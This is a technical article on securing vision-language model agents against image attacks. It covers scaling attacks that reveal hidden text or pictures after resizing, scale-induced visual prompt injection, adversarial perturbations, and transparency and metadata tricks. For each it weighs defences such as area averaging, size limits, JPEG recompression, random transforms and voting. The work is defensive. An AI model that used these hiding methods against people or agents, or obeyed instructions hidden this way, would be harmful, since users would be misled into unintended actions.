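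Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking images. If software has to transform an image, the firm recommends showing the user a preview of what the model receives, even in command-line tools. It considers it more important to prevent text in an image from starting a sensitive action without the user's explicit confirmation. In a later talk at Black Hat Europe, Trail of Bits extended the warning to other preprocessing, including dithering, which imitates missing colours with patterns of dots.

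### Which methods are safe

Quiring and colleagues checked the window widths in the source code of three imaging libraries. OpenCV and TensorFlow used fixed windows for nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic scaling, so an attack becomes possible once the scaling ratio exceeds the window width. Pillow, Python's usual imaging library, widened its windows as the ratio increased for every method except nearest-neighbour. Area averaging used all pixels in all three libraries.

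They then tested these methods on 600 pairs of photographs, shrinking each by a factor between 2 and 10. The attacks almost always controlled the small image, even with Pillow's wider windows. At full size, the 36 participants missed the hidden picture in most of the OpenCV and TensorFlow images once the factor was above 5, but they always noticed it with Pillow's bilinear and bicubic scaling.

Attackers who planned for the safer methods did no better. When they could change only two pixels per window freely and the others by at most 10, the attack on Pillow failed every time with bilinear scaling and succeeded once in 120 attempts with bicubic. Against area averaging, attackers could still make the downscaled image look like anything they chose, but they typically had to change about half the pixels, which in every case largely overwrote the original photograph.

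"Safe" therefore means that a person who looks at the full-size image will notice something wrong. When an agent browses alone, there may be nobody checking. If the attacker writes the instruction visibly, the attack becomes an ordinary visual prompt injection. Safe scaling is still useful because a moderator or automatic text detector that checks the full-size image sees roughly what the model sees.

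Safe scaling can also leave faint traces of the attack, which sometimes made the classifier give a wrong answer, though not the one the attacker wanted. Quiring and colleagues offer a filter that removes these traces by finding the pixels that a vulnerable scaling method would use and replacing each with the median of its neighbours before the image is shrunk. The filter stopped every attack in the first round of tests, restored the original prediction in more than 99% of cases, and kept the classifier's prediction on about 99% of untouched photographs.

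That result is unlikely to carry over to text. When an image shrinks by a factor of 4, the filter takes the median over a window 8 pixels wide. A letter stroke 2 pixels wide fills only a quarter of it, so the median is the background colour and the stroke disappears. For screenshots and documents, area averaging or Pillow's anti-aliased methods are a better choice.

The versions that Quiring and colleagues examined date from around 2019, and library defaults can change. A developer can check the current behaviour with a white image that has one black pixel in the same position in every 4×4 block. Shrinking this image by a factor of 4 with a safe method gives an even light grey of about 239, wherever the black pixel is in the block. Nearest-neighbour gives solid black for one of the 16 possible positions and pure white for the other 15. The test should run on the agent's actual software, because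 different components may use different libraries.

Software can also check an image for tampering before shrinking it. Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023), in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, report that attacks that replace the whole shrunken image can be detected reliably, even when the attacker knows the detector. Detection remained strong when the attacker altered only a small part of the image, which is more likely on a web page.

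### An attack that averaging does not stop

A newer attack hides text without aliasing. *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* uses an image generator to blend lettering into busy textures such as foliage or woven fabric. At full size, the texture dominates. In a much smaller copy, the fine texture averages out and the broad shapes of the letters remain. Area averaging cannot prevent this attack, because averaging the pixels is what brings out the message.

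The team tested 300 such images on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.5-Plus and Gemini 3 Flash. When the 512-pixel images were shrunk to 64 pixels, the attack succeeded 58.8% of the time on average. That rate fell to 17.7% at 128 pixels, 6.9% at 224 and 5.6% at 336. The attack is therefore mainly a concern when an image shrinks by a factor of 4 or more, which can easily happen when a browser fits a seller's photo into a thumbnail.

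Reading the hidden message seldom led to a harmful action. When the team put the images on web pages, Gemini 3 Flash detected a hidden instruction in 68% of cases, compared with 37% at baseline, but took a harmful action in only 4.0%, compared with 2.3%. For GPT-4o, harmful actions rose from 1.7% to 3.7% of cases. Over 300 cases, these increases amount to five or six extra harmful actions per model, which could be chance.

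Generic preprocessing made no measurable difference in a separate test on 100 images. The attack succeeded 68% of the time with no defence, and between 67% and 69% of the time with area averaging, median filtering, JPEG compression, blurring or random masking. The team's own detector, ScaleGuard, cut the success rate from 61% to 24%. It reads the full-size image and nine smaller copies, and rejects the image if the same text keeps appearing in the small copies but not in the large one. ScaleGuard still cut the rate from 43% to 15% after the attacker had retrained once against it.

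ScaleGuard rejected none of 70 clean images, but with so small a sample, its true false-alarm rate could still be about 4%. At that rate, an agent that checks 20 independent images would probably have at least one false alarm. Each check also requires reading the image ten times, so ScaleGuard suits an occasional upload better than every screenshot in a long task.

Zeeshan and Satti (2025), in *Chameleon*, report much higher success rates for an attack that adjusts itself to the model's answers, but their evidence is weak. They tested only Gemini 2.5 Flash on 20 images, and the success rate is 84.5% in their summary but 87% to 91% in their results. Success hardly varied between nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic scaling. A true scaling attack depends heavily on the scaling method, so something other than hidden content may have changed the model's answers.

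### Preventing hidden content

An attacker can raise the scaling ratio by supplying a larger image. Anthropic accepts images of up to 8000×8000 pixels if the file is small enough. Under its size rules, an image that large shrinks to 1092×1092 on older Claude models and to about 1932×1932 on newer ones, ratios of 7.3 and 4.1. If the developer rejects any image more than twice the size the model receives, in width or height, even bilinear scaling with a fixed window uses every pixel. Rejecting every image that would need shrinking removes the problem at that step.

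If a developer sets the "oversized_image" option in Anthropic's interface to "error", the server refuses an oversized image instead of shrinking it, and reports the largest size that would fit. Anthropic offers the option mainly to keep click coordinates correct, but it also stops the server from shrinking images without the developer's knowledge. This protection still holds after a later change, such as a switch to a model with a lower size limit. The option doesn't cover PDF files.

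A strict limit is inconvenient for users because an ordinary phone photo is about 4,000 pixels wide. Developers can instead accept the file and shrink it once, with area averaging or an anti-aliased method, to exactly the size the model will use. Anthropic publishes a short function that calculates this size. A developer who guesses it risks having the image resized twice. For example, shrinking a 1920×1080 screenshot to the older models' side limit of 1568 pixels produces a 1568×882 image, which still exceeds the token limit. The server then shrinks it to 1456×819 by a method the developer didn't choose, which blurs the text again.

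Browsers also resize images, which the agent's developer may overlook. A shop page may show a 2,000-pixel photo at a width of 176 pixels, shrinking it by a factor of more than 11. Xiao and colleagues found that mainstream browsers were vulnerable to scaling attacks. Limits on uploads to the model do not prevent such attacks, because the browser's resize has already made the hidden content visible in the screenshot. However, a person watching the same screen can see it too.

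A preview helps only if it is the exact image the model receives. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) describes images that look harmless both at full size and at intermediate sizes, and change only at the size the machine uses. A thumbnail can therefore be as misleading as the original. Few users will inspect every screenshot in a 20-step task, but the agent's software can save the exact images the model receives for an investigator to review later. Any automatic check for suspicious text should run on those same images.

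Trail of Bits argues against relying on the least vulnerable scaling algorithm. This seems too pessimistic for attacks based on aliasing, because area averaging defended well against attackers who knew about it. But the texture attack supports the firm's caution, because it worked equally well with area averaging. A safe method and a limit on the scaling ratio complement each other, because the method stops hidden pixels from dominating the resized image and the limit keeps coarse shapes from turning into words.

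### What happens to small text

The height of a letter shrinks in the same proportion as the image:

new height = old height × new width / old width

The table applies this to capital letters 10 pixels tall, which is a common size for small print on a screen.

| Original image | Image the model receives | Height of a 10-pixel letter |
|---|---|---|
| 1920×1080 screenshot, newer Claude models | 1920×1080 | 10 pixels |
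| A4 scan of 1075×1520, older Claude models | 924×1307 | 8.6 pixels |
| 1920×1080 screenshot, older Claude models | 1456×819 | 7.6 pixels |
| 3840×2160 screenshot, newer Claude models | 2576×1449 | 6.7 pixels |
| 3840×2160 screenshot, older Claude models | 1456×819 | 3.8 pixels |
| 1920×1080 screenshot, OpenAI's "low" detail setting | 512×288 | 2.7 pixels |

In the chart-reading tests described earlier, most models read clean text well until the letters shrank to about 5 pixels. By that standard, the older Claude models can't reliably read small print from a 3840×2160 screen. However, many people who use such a large screen set the system to draw everything at double size, which brings a letter back to 7.6 pixels. By the same standard, OpenAI's "low" setting is unsuitable for reading small text. Some purifiers work at 256×256 pixels, which would leave letters from a 1920-pixel screenshot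 little more than one pixel tall.

The scaling method matters as well as the size. Shrinking a 3840-pixel screenshot to 1456 pixels reduces it by a factor of 2.64. At that ratio, nearest-neighbour scaling drops a vertical stroke one pixel wide 62% of the time and a decimal point two pixels square 42% of the time. Losing the point turns 1.50 into 150. Area averaging keeps both marks but makes them paler, with at most 38% of the original contrast for the stroke and 57% for the point. Area averaging is therefore both safer and better for reading prices. Anti-aliased bicubic scaling usually keeps edges crisper than area averaging, so it's a reasonable choice for text.

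Letter height only roughly predicts how many answers an agent will get wrong. For document questions, a developer can run the same pages at each size the agent might use and compare each page's results across sizes. Scores on large headings will not show how much accuracy is lost on smaller text.

Shrinking a screenshot also makes things on the screen harder to locate. At a ratio of 2.64, a spreadsheet divider 2 pixels wide becomes less than one pixel wide and may be too faint to find. An error of one pixel in the small image also becomes an error of nearly three pixels on the real screen once the software converts the click position, which is enough to miss a divider or a single character, though not a large button.

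Model makers have reduced the problem by raising their limits. With Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic began allowing more than three times as many pixels as before. The extra detail raises the cost. At the price of Claude Opus 5.5, a thousand screenshots of 3840×2160 pixels cost about $19, or about $6 if the developer first shrinks them to 1456×819. When a request contains more than 20 images, including earlier screenshots that the agent sends again, the server rejects images above a stricter size limit, so Anthropic advises keeping every side to 3,000 pixels or less. An agent that reads large scans may therefore work for 20 pages and fail on the next.

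Developers can often avoid resizing screenshots. If the agent runs in its own browser, the developer can set the window to a size that the model accepts, such as 1456×819 for the older Claude models. The browser then draws the letters at their normal height and nothing shrinks the screenshot afterwards. Less of the page fits in the window, so the agent needs more steps to scroll through it.

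## Cropping, shifting and rotating, and keeping clicks accurate

Even when a screenshot needs no resizing, a developer can shift it inside a slightly larger frame, crop its edges or rotate it by a few degrees. These small changes keep the page readable but can ruin a perturbation that depends on exact pixel positions. They also change where buttons appear in the image, so the agent's software has to convert each click's coordinates back to those of the real screen.

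### Why one pixel can matter

A VLM cuts an image into a fixed grid of patches and multiplies each pixel by a weight that depends on its position within the patch. An attacker who has a copy of the model can choose each pixel change to suit these weights. Suppose four neighbouring positions have the weights 3, −1, −2 and 2. If the attacker adds 8 to the pixels with positive weights and subtracts 8 from the others, the patch's response rises by 8 × (3 + 1 + 2 + 2) = 64. If the image then shifts one pixel to the right, and the attacker's pattern repeats across patches, the four changes become +8, +8, −8 and −8, and the response rises by only 16.

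Some movements don't break this alignment. With patches 28 pixels wide, a shift of exactly 28 pixels moves the contents of each patch intact into the next one. Smooth perturbations, in which neighbouring pixels change by similar amounts, also survive small shifts, because each weight is still multiplied by nearly the same change. Written instructions survive shifts too, since a model can read them anywhere in the image.

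### Random transforms in image classifiers

The early evidence comes from image classifiers. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, enlarged each 299×299 photograph to a random size of up to 330 pixels and placed it at a random position in a blank 331×331 frame. This gave 12,528 possible versions of each. On clean images that every network had classified correctly, accuracy fell from 100% to between 97.3% and 99.3%.

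The gain depended on the kind of attack. Two attacks that adjust the image many times left the networks with less than 1% accuracy, and randomisation restored it to at least 96.9%. These attacks are designed to find the smallest change that produces a wrong answer, so a slight disturbance easily undoes them. A cruder attack, which changes all the pixels in a single larger step, was harder to undo. With that attack at its largest setting, randomisation raised the accuracy of one network, Inception-v3, only from 33.0% to 52.4%.

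A separate test measured the effect of a one-pixel shift alone. A 330×330 image fits into a 331×331 frame in four positions. Xie and colleagues computed perturbations against three of them, then tested the network on the perturbed images in the fourth. Under the strongest attack, Inception-v3 classified 0.8% of images correctly in the three positions the attack used and 70.2% in the fourth. But attackers who computed perturbations against 21 versions of the full defence cut the network's accuracy from 96.9% to 62.9%, an early sign that randomness protects less when the attacker plans for it.

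Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, took 30 random crops from each photograph, enlarged them and averaged the network's predictions. Between 40% and 60% of the predictions on attacked images were correct, compared with the network's maximum of 76%. Accuracy on clean images fell by about 11 points, to 65.4%. Each crop covered only 16% of the photograph, which may be enough to recognise a dog, but most crops of that size would miss the total on an invoice.

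Raff, Sylvester and colleagues (2019), in *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense*, combined many weak defences, including crops, swirls, noise and compression. In NVIDIA's *Combating Adversarial Attacks with a Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT)*, the project team reports that the defence applied up to 10 transforms to each image, drawn from a pool of 25. Accuracy under attack rose from 0% to 36%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 76% to 65%. The team tested the defence against attackers who knew about it, and spent almost a year of computing time on the attacks.

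The defence later proved weaker than this result suggested. To plan for a transform, an attacker has to work out how changing the original pixels affects the transformed ones. The team's attack estimated this with a small neural network that imitated each transform. In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) point out that each pixel in the imitation could depend only on pixels fewer than 11 positions away, whereas a crop can move pixels much further. They rebuilt the defence for a ten-class test and attacked it using exact calculations wherever possible. This reduced accuracy to 25%, compared with 52% under the original type of attack.

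Sitawarin and colleagues also tuned their own version of the defence to be as robust as possible. It kept 70.8% accuracy against a standard attack on random transforms but only 6.3% against their improved attack. With geometric transforms alone, accuracy was 88.4% on clean images, about 7 points below an ordinary network's 95.4%, and 0.8% under attack at a budget of 16/255. These transforms therefore gave almost no protection against a capable adaptive attacker.

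### Results on vision-language models

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack*, tested similar defences on VLMs. Their attack uses a perturbation, with an average budget of 16/255, to make the model answer a different question from the one the user asked. Despite the attack's name, it places no readable instruction in the image. In one test, the user asks whether any cutlery is visible, but the attacker wants the model to name an animal instead (a sheep).

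The team computed the perturbations on one model, MiniGPT4-llama2, and tested them on that model and four others. The table gives the attack success rate, averaged over the five models, on everyday scenes (MSCOCO), photographs of single objects (ImageNet) and photographs that contain text (TextVQA).

| Defence | MSCOCO | ImageNet | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 90.3% | 73.9% |
| Random resizing and padding | 16.5% | 29.7% | 26.0% |
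| Random rotation of up to 15 degrees | 17.5% | 29.3% | 24.4% |
| JPEG at quality 75 | 9.4% | 18.1% | 17.8% |
| Comparing partial crops | 29.4% | 39.0% | 25.2% |
| Voting over five randomly masked copies | 0.6% | 1.7% | 6.4% |

Random movement helped considerably, even though the attacker had optimised the perturbation to survive scaling, rotation, blur and noise. JPEG compression did better than random resizing and padding in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and image set. The padding defence resampled each image twice, so it is unclear how much of its effect came from movement and how much from slight blurring.

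The partial-crop defence asks the model about three crops, then adds those answers to a prompt about the full image. It was least reliable on the model the attacker used to compute the perturbation, where the attack still succeeded 53%, 72% and 55% of the time on the three image sets. On another model, BLIP-2, the defence cut the attack's success rate to between 0% and 7%. The final answer still depends on the full, tampered image, which is likely a weakness.

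Yang and colleagues report neither clean accuracy nor robust accuracy for any of these defences, so the table doesn't show whether users would get correct answers. They sampled 500 images per set, but rates such as 0.98% suggest that each test used about 100. With 100 images, a success rate of 20% has a margin of error of about 8 points.

The five models are also old and small. The same perturbations succeeded only 8% to 26% of the time against the more recent Qwen2.5-VL with no defence, and the team did not test the defences on it.

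### Converting a click back to the real screen

None of these tests involved clicking. When an agent returns coordinates, its software has to reverse every change made to the image. Suppose the software crops *c* pixels from the left edge, scales the rest by a factor *s*, and adds *p* pixels of padding on the left. A point at *x* moves to

*x*′ = *s*(*x* − *c*) + *p*

and the software converts a click back with

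*x* = (*x*′ − *p*)/*s* + *c*

The vertical position works the same way, with its own crop and padding. For example, take a scale of 0.5, a crop of (16, 8) and padding of (10, 6). If the model clicks at (410, 306), the real position is ((410 − 10)/0.5 + 16, (306 − 6)/0.5 + 8), or (816, 608). Software that skipped the conversion would click about 500 pixels away. If it left out only the padding, it would miss by 20 pixels horizontally and 12 vertically, enough to hit the wrong icon in a toolbar.

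When a screenshot has been shrunk, converting the click back to the original coordinates also enlarges the model's errors, here from one pixel to two. Enlarging the image reduces them, which is one reason several recent systems crop and enlarge part of a screenshot to find small buttons. *RankGround* (2026) notes that the conversion itself adds no approximation error. In *GUI-Lens* (2026), each crop becomes the input for the next, so the software has to convert the final click's coordinates back through every crop.

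If a model answers on a fixed scale, such as 0 to 1000, the software can divide each coordinate by its range, as *PreView* (2026) does, to get a fraction of the crop's width or height. If the image is padded, the fraction applies to the whole padded image, so the software has to convert it to pixels before removing the padding.

Random transforms create further problems:

- **Clicks on the border.** In the example above, a click at (5, 306) lies in the padding. The formula converts it to (6, 608), which is a real position on the screen, but in the strip that the crop removed. The agent would be clicking on something the model never saw, so the software should reject the click and ask again.
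- **Old screenshots.** Agents often keep earlier screenshots in the conversation. If each has a different random offset, the model may reuse a position from an old image, and the software will convert it with the new offset. Using one random offset for the whole task avoids this, but gives the attacker a fixed target within that task.
- **Size limits.** A 1456×819 screenshot just fits the older Claude models. Adding 16 pixels to its width and height raises it from 1,560 to 1,590 tokens, above the limit of 1,568. If the server then shrinks the image, the conversion needs another scale factor.

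Rotation needs a different formula. If the software turns the image clockwise by an angle θ around its centre (*m*, *n*), it converts a click back with

*x* = *m* + (*x*′ − *m*) cos θ + (*y*′ − *n*) sin θ

*y* = *n* − (*x*′ − *m*) sin θ + (*y*′ − *n*) cos θ

### Toolbars, page edges and lines of text

For screenshots, random padding is a better choice than random cropping. Cropping a photograph does little harm because the subject is usually near the middle, but the edges of a screen hold menus, browser tabs, scroll bars and the buttons that close windows. A crop of 16 pixels can remove half a menu bar. Padding keeps everything at the edges, and if the software shifts the image by whole pixels without changing its scale, every letter stays as sharp as before.

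Rotation does more damage. Turning a 1920×1080 screenshot clockwise by only 2 degrees leaves the right end of a full-width toolbar 67 pixels lower than the left. If the frame stays the same size, the screenshot's top left corner moves 33 pixels above the frame's top edge, which can cut off a browser tab or a menu. The software also recalculates almost every pixel, which softens small text.

At the same angle, a 600-pixel-wide row on an invoice drifts by 21 pixels, about the distance between two lines of small print, so a price on the right can end up level with the description from a neighbouring row. Yang and colleagues tested rotations of up to 15 degrees, which are far too strong for such a page. Mirror images, which some of the classifier defences used, are unsuitable for any page with text because they reverse the letters.

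### How image changes affect finding a button

*GUI grounding* is the task of finding the place on a screen that matches an instruction. Zhao, Chen and Wang (2025), in *On the Robustness of GUI Grounding Models Against Image Attacks*, tested three models of about 7 billion parameters on ScreenSpot-v2. Blur, noise, and changes of colour and contrast did limited harm at the strengths they chose. The largest drop was 5.3 points, for OS-Atlas under blur.

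Low resolution reduced accuracy much more. When Zhao and colleagues limited each image to about 200,000 pixels, roughly a tenth of a 1920×1080 screenshot, OS-Atlas's accuracy fell from 82.3% to 44.9% and that of another model, UGround, fell from 86.8% to 70.2%. A defence borrowed from image classifiers would leave only about 110,000 pixels if it kept its original 331×331 frame.

Low resolution also made the models easier to attack. With full access to the model and a perturbation limit of 16/255, the attacker tried to make the model click in a tiny area at the top left of the screen. This worked on UGround in 9.9% of cases at high resolution and 23.3% at low resolution. The result suggests that a developer who permanently lowers the resolution gives an informed attacker an easier target. It doesn't show that shrinking an image strengthens a perturbation already in it, because the attacker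 computed each perturbation for the resolution in use.

Zhao and colleagues left out rotation and changes of perspective because screenshots don't come from a tilted camera. In *MVP*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2025) found that cropping just a few pixels from a screenshot could turn a correct click into a wrong one or the reverse, especially on high-resolution screens with small targets. A shift can therefore reduce click accuracy on screenshots that haven't been attacked, even if it leaves the text perfectly sharp.

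### Voting over several copies

Since a random movement can spoil a correct answer, a developer can give the model several copies, each moved differently, and combine the results. If each of five copies independently leads to the right answer 80% of the time, the majority is right 94% of the time. Voting also weakens an attack that succeeds on fewer than half of the copies, but it strengthens one that succeeds on more than half. With five independent copies, a 25% success rate would fall to 10%, while a 60% rate would rise to 68%.

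Real copies are not independent. If a decimal point is too faint to read in one copy, it will probably be too faint in all five, and voting can't restore it. Voting recovers accuracy mainly when copies fail for different reasons, such as when one crop cuts off a label that the others keep. Voting also can't remove visible decoys. *Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?* (2026) describes an attack that misled 19 models by adding harmless-looking icons to screenshots, and every shifted copy would still contain those icons.

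Sitawarin and colleagues used 20 copies of each image and found that averaging the network's probabilities across them balanced clean and robust accuracy better than a majority vote, which did poorly on clean images. Developers who get only text back from a model usually can't average probabilities, so they have to vote on commands. Two clicks should count as the same vote if they land on the same element, even if their coordinates differ slightly.

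The software first has to convert each click position back to real screen coordinates. Suppose the converted positions are near (816, 608) for three copies and near (400, 200) for two. Their average is about (650, 445), which may be an empty part of the page. Zhang and colleagues instead click at the centre of the densest group, here near (816, 608). They use the method to improve ordinary accuracy, and choose the crops based on the model's attention. A perturbation that attracts attention, such as the one by Seip and Hein, might influence that choice, so random crops seem safer for defence.

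Voting over five copies requires five model calls per step, or 100 for a 20-step task. *RankGround* measured between 0.21 and 0.81 seconds for one call to a model that locates elements. At that speed, making the four extra calls per step one after another would add about 17 to 65 seconds to the task. Running them at the same time avoids most of the delay but doesn't reduce the number of calls.

A developer can limit the extra model runs by using voting only before important actions, such as a payment. If the model's answers differ between copies, the agent can stop and ask the user. Some of these stops will be false alarms, because a small crop can change the agent's clicks even on a page nobody has tampered with.

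## Re-encoding and filtering: JPEG, fewer colours, blur and noise

JPEG compression, colour reduction, blur and added noise change a screenshot's pixel values but leave everything in place, unlike shifting, which moves the pixels and barely changes their values. These methods therefore don't require converting click coordinates afterwards, but they can make small text harder to read.

### How JPEG works

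JPEG saves space by storing fine detail less exactly than broad shapes. Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2018), in *SHIELD*, describe four main steps:

1. The software converts each pixel from red, green and blue into one brightness value and two colour values. Brightness is 0.299 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue.
2. It usually keeps only one pair of colour values for each square of 2×2 pixels, because people see differences in brightness more sharply than differences in colour. Engineers call this *chroma subsampling*.
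3. It cuts the brightness and colour values into blocks of 8×8 and applies a cosine transform to each block. The transform describes the 64 values as a mixture of 64 fixed wave patterns, from a flat tone to a fine checkerboard. The amount of each pattern is its *coefficient*.
4. It divides each coefficient by a step size and rounds the result to a whole number.

To display the image, software multiplies each stored number by its step and reverses the transform and the colour conversion. Apart from the handling of colour, only the rounding discards information (Aydemir, Temizel and Taşkaya Temizel, 2018, *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples*).

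Suppose a coefficient is 37 and its step is 10. The software rounds 3.7 to 4, which later becomes 40. Every coefficient between 35 and 45 ends up as 40, so any change between −2 and +8 has no effect. But if an attacker lowers the coefficient by 3, to 34, it becomes 30, which is 10 lower than it would have been without the attack.

The quality setting, from 1 to 100, controls the size of the steps. The table gives the brightness steps in the most widely used JPEG software.

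| Quality | Step for the block's average brightness | Step for the finest pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 3 | 20 |
| 75 | 8 | 50 |
| 60 | 13 | 79 |
| 50 | 16 | 99 |
| 20 | 40 | 248 |
| 10 | 80 | 255 |

### Which perturbations the rounding removes

In a plain area, such as the margin of a page, the coefficients of the fine patterns are close to zero, so JPEG erases any change to them smaller than half a step. An attacker who uses a whole budget of 8/255 on the finest pattern can raise its coefficient to about 53. That change survives at quality 75, where half a step is 25, but not at quality 20, where half a step is 124. With a budget of 64/255, the coefficient can reach about 420, which is too large for any quality setting to erase.

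Smooth changes survive more easily, because JPEG rounds coarse patterns in smaller steps. Brightening a whole block by 8 levels raises its first coefficient by 64. At quality 75 that is eight steps, so the change survives intact. At quality 10 it still survives about four times out of five, but the block becomes 10 levels brighter instead of 8.

Lin and colleagues tested how much of JPEG's benefit comes from this erasing. If a coefficient has a step *Q* and lies a distance *r* from the nearest multiple of *Q*, JPEG is certain to erase any change smaller than *Q*/2 − *r*, in either direction. For example, with a step of 10, a coefficient of 37 is 3 from the nearest multiple, so the limit is 5 − 3 = 2. They calculated the share of each image's coefficients that stayed within the limit. Agents answered correctly somewhat more often when the share was high, but the link was weak, with rank correlations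 of 0.19 on photographs with text and 0.26 on shop pages (1 would be a perfect match). Erasing individual changes therefore explains only a small part of the benefit. JPEG may also stop a perturbation from working by distorting it without erasing it.

### What happens to small and coloured text

A letter has sharp edges, which the cosine transform can represent only with many fine patterns. Rounding removes some of these patterns, so strokes soften and faint ripples appear around the letters.

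JPEG compression can erase pale marks completely. At quality 10, a decimal point two pixels square and 30 levels darker than the white page disappears, because each of its coefficients rounds to the same value as for blank paper. At quality 75, it remains as a slightly blurred dot. A black decimal point leaves a smudge even at quality 10.

Chroma subsampling can also make coloured text harder to read. When a red stroke one pixel wide runs down a white page, subsampling mixes its colour with the white beside it, but the stroke usually remains legible because it is still darker than the page. Pure red text on a dark grey of the same brightness (76 out of 255) differs from its background only in colour, and a one-pixel stroke loses about half its contrast. JPEG also rounds colour more coarsely than brightness for most patterns. A developer can switch chroma subsampling off, which prevents the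 mixing but not the rounding.

Compression affects some models more than others. *Reading ≠ Seeing* tested questions about typography, such as recognising a font, on damaged images. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest on clean images, at 66.7%, but lost 10.2 points under JPEG compression and 17.3 under blur. Qwen3-VL-8B scored between 46% and 53% in every condition. Mild compression raised GPT-5.2's score from 53.5% to 61.8%. Recognising a font depends on finer detail than reading a word, so these losses probably overstate the effect on reading.

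Compression that people can't see may still change a model's answers. *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile* (2025) compared JPEG qualities of 70, 80 and 90 on tests that ask about places marked on an image. When models had similar scores, the choice of quality could change their ranking. Many web agents also draw numbered labels on screenshots, so it is safer to add the labels after compression. *Benchmarking and Enhancing VLM for Compressed Image Understanding* (2025) is a useful example of how to test the effect of compression on reading text. It tests nine VLMs on uncompressed images and on images compressed in four formats, including the 1,000 images in OCRBench.

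### Fewer colours, blur and noise

*Bit-depth reduction* rounds the pixel values directly. With 3 bits per channel, each colour has only eight levels, about 36 apart. Values of 120 and 112 both become 109, so a change of −8 disappears. But 128 becomes 146, so a change of +8 grows to 37. Black text on white stays sharp because the method doesn't mix neighbouring pixels, but pale text can disappear. With 2 bits, the levels are 0, 85, 170 and 255, so light grey lettering with a value of 220 becomes 255, the same as a white page.

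*Blur* replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood. A Gaussian blur with a radius of 1 pixel removes almost all of a pattern that alternates from one pixel to the next, but leaves about 73% of a pattern that repeats every eight pixels. It also cuts the contrast of a one-pixel stroke to about 40%. An attacker can therefore choose a smoother pattern that mostly survives the blur, while the thin strokes in a user's invoice still lose contrast.

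*Added noise* changes every pixel by a random amount. It rarely cancels a perturbation, because the attacker's changes all push the model in the same direction while random changes mostly offset one another. For example, if part of a model adds up the 784 pixels of a 28×28 patch, each weighted 1 or −1, a perturbation of 8 per pixel whose signs match the weights shifts the sum by 784 × 8 = 6,272. Noise with a standard deviation of 8 typically shifts it by √784 × 8 = 224. Noise is therefore most likely to help when the perturbation was barely strong enough to change the answer.

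### What rewriting the file removes

An image file can contain more than the picture a person sees. Decoding the file to plain pixels and writing a new one removes much of the extra content, even without compression or blur.

Transparency is the best-documented problem. Some formats store a fourth value for each pixel, called alpha, which says how opaque it is. A browser blends the pixel with whatever lies behind it:

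displayed value = α × stored value + (1 − α) × background

A black pixel at 2% opacity looks almost pure white (a value of 250) to a person viewing it on a white page. Software that ignores alpha reads the same pixel as black. An attacker can therefore draw one picture for people and another for the model.

*Transparency Attacks* (2024) demonstrated the mismatch between what people see and what models process on object detectors, image generators and GPT-4's vision model. In an example from *Exploiting Alpha Transparency In Language And Vision-Based AI Systems* (2024), people saw a stock chart with a rising line, but the February 2024 version of GPT-4's vision model described a hidden chart with a falling one. *AlphaDog* (Xia and Chen, 2025) presents a version of the attack that needs no copy of the model and no trial queries. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2025) extends the technique to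 video.

Deleting the alpha values reveals the hidden picture, so the developer's software has to blend the image onto a background first, ideally the one the user sees, and then save it without alpha. Screenshots are much less exposed because the browser has already blended the image. The main risk is files that an agent opens directly, such as email attachments. The tests on GPT-4 are old, and a current provider may blend transparency correctly, which is worth checking with a harmless test image.

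Metadata is text stored alongside the pixels. *Self-Supervised AI-Generated Image Detection* (2025) lists the camera model, exposure settings, time and GPS position among the metadata a photograph can include. Anyone can edit these fields, so an attacker can use them to pass text to the model if the agent's software adds them to the prompt. Re-encoding the image removes them unless the software copies them to the new file. Phones often store a photo sideways with a field that records how to turn it, so the software needs to rotate the picture before dropping that field, or the model will receive it sideways.

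Captions and alternative text are usually stored outside the image file, so re-encoding the image doesn't change them. *Hidden in the Metadata* (Edemacu, 2026) describes an attack on systems that look up pictures in a database before answering. The attacker edits only the pictures' captions, tags or alternative text. The new text matches the expected question closely enough that the system retrieves the entry, and fits the picture well enough to pass a consistency check. An agent that reads the text of web pages as well as screenshots needs a separate defence for that text.

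Files can also hold extra frames or pages. An animated GIF may show a harmless picture first and something else later, so a security check that reads only the first frame can miss what the model receives. Saving a single frame as a new file ensures that the check and the model get the same picture.

Attackers can also hide data in the lowest bits of the pixel values, where a change of 1 out of 255 is invisible. A VLM doesn't read such data as text, but a program the agent runs could extract it. According to *Odysseus* (2025), JPEG compression makes this data unrecoverable. Saving the image as a PNG leaves the data intact because PNG preserves every pixel value. *Odysseus* also describes methods that work with JPEG files by hiding data in JPEG's rounded coefficients. Recompressing at a different quality changes many of those coefficients, but the data may survive if the method was built to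 tolerate errors.

The software should choose one frame, turn it upright and blend the transparency before it resizes or filters anything. Decoders sometimes have security flaws, so it is sensible to decode images in an isolated process.

### Early tests on image classifiers

JPEG's good reputation as a defence dates from tests on classifiers. Das and colleagues tested it on 50,000 photographs, against attackers who had a copy of the classifier but didn't know about the defence. One attack, designed to find the smallest change that produces a wrong answer, cut accuracy from 75.6% to 10.3%. Compression at quality 90 restored it to 74.4% and lowered accuracy on clean photographs by less than 1 percentage point.

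A stronger attack, which repeatedly changes pixels up to a limit of 4/255, was harder to undo. It cut accuracy to 7.5%, and JPEG compression at quality 90 restored only 55.2%. Quality 20 restored 62.4% but lowered accuracy on clean photographs by 7.9 points. A 5×5-pixel median filter lowered accuracy on clean photographs by 17.1 points and was less effective against the attack.

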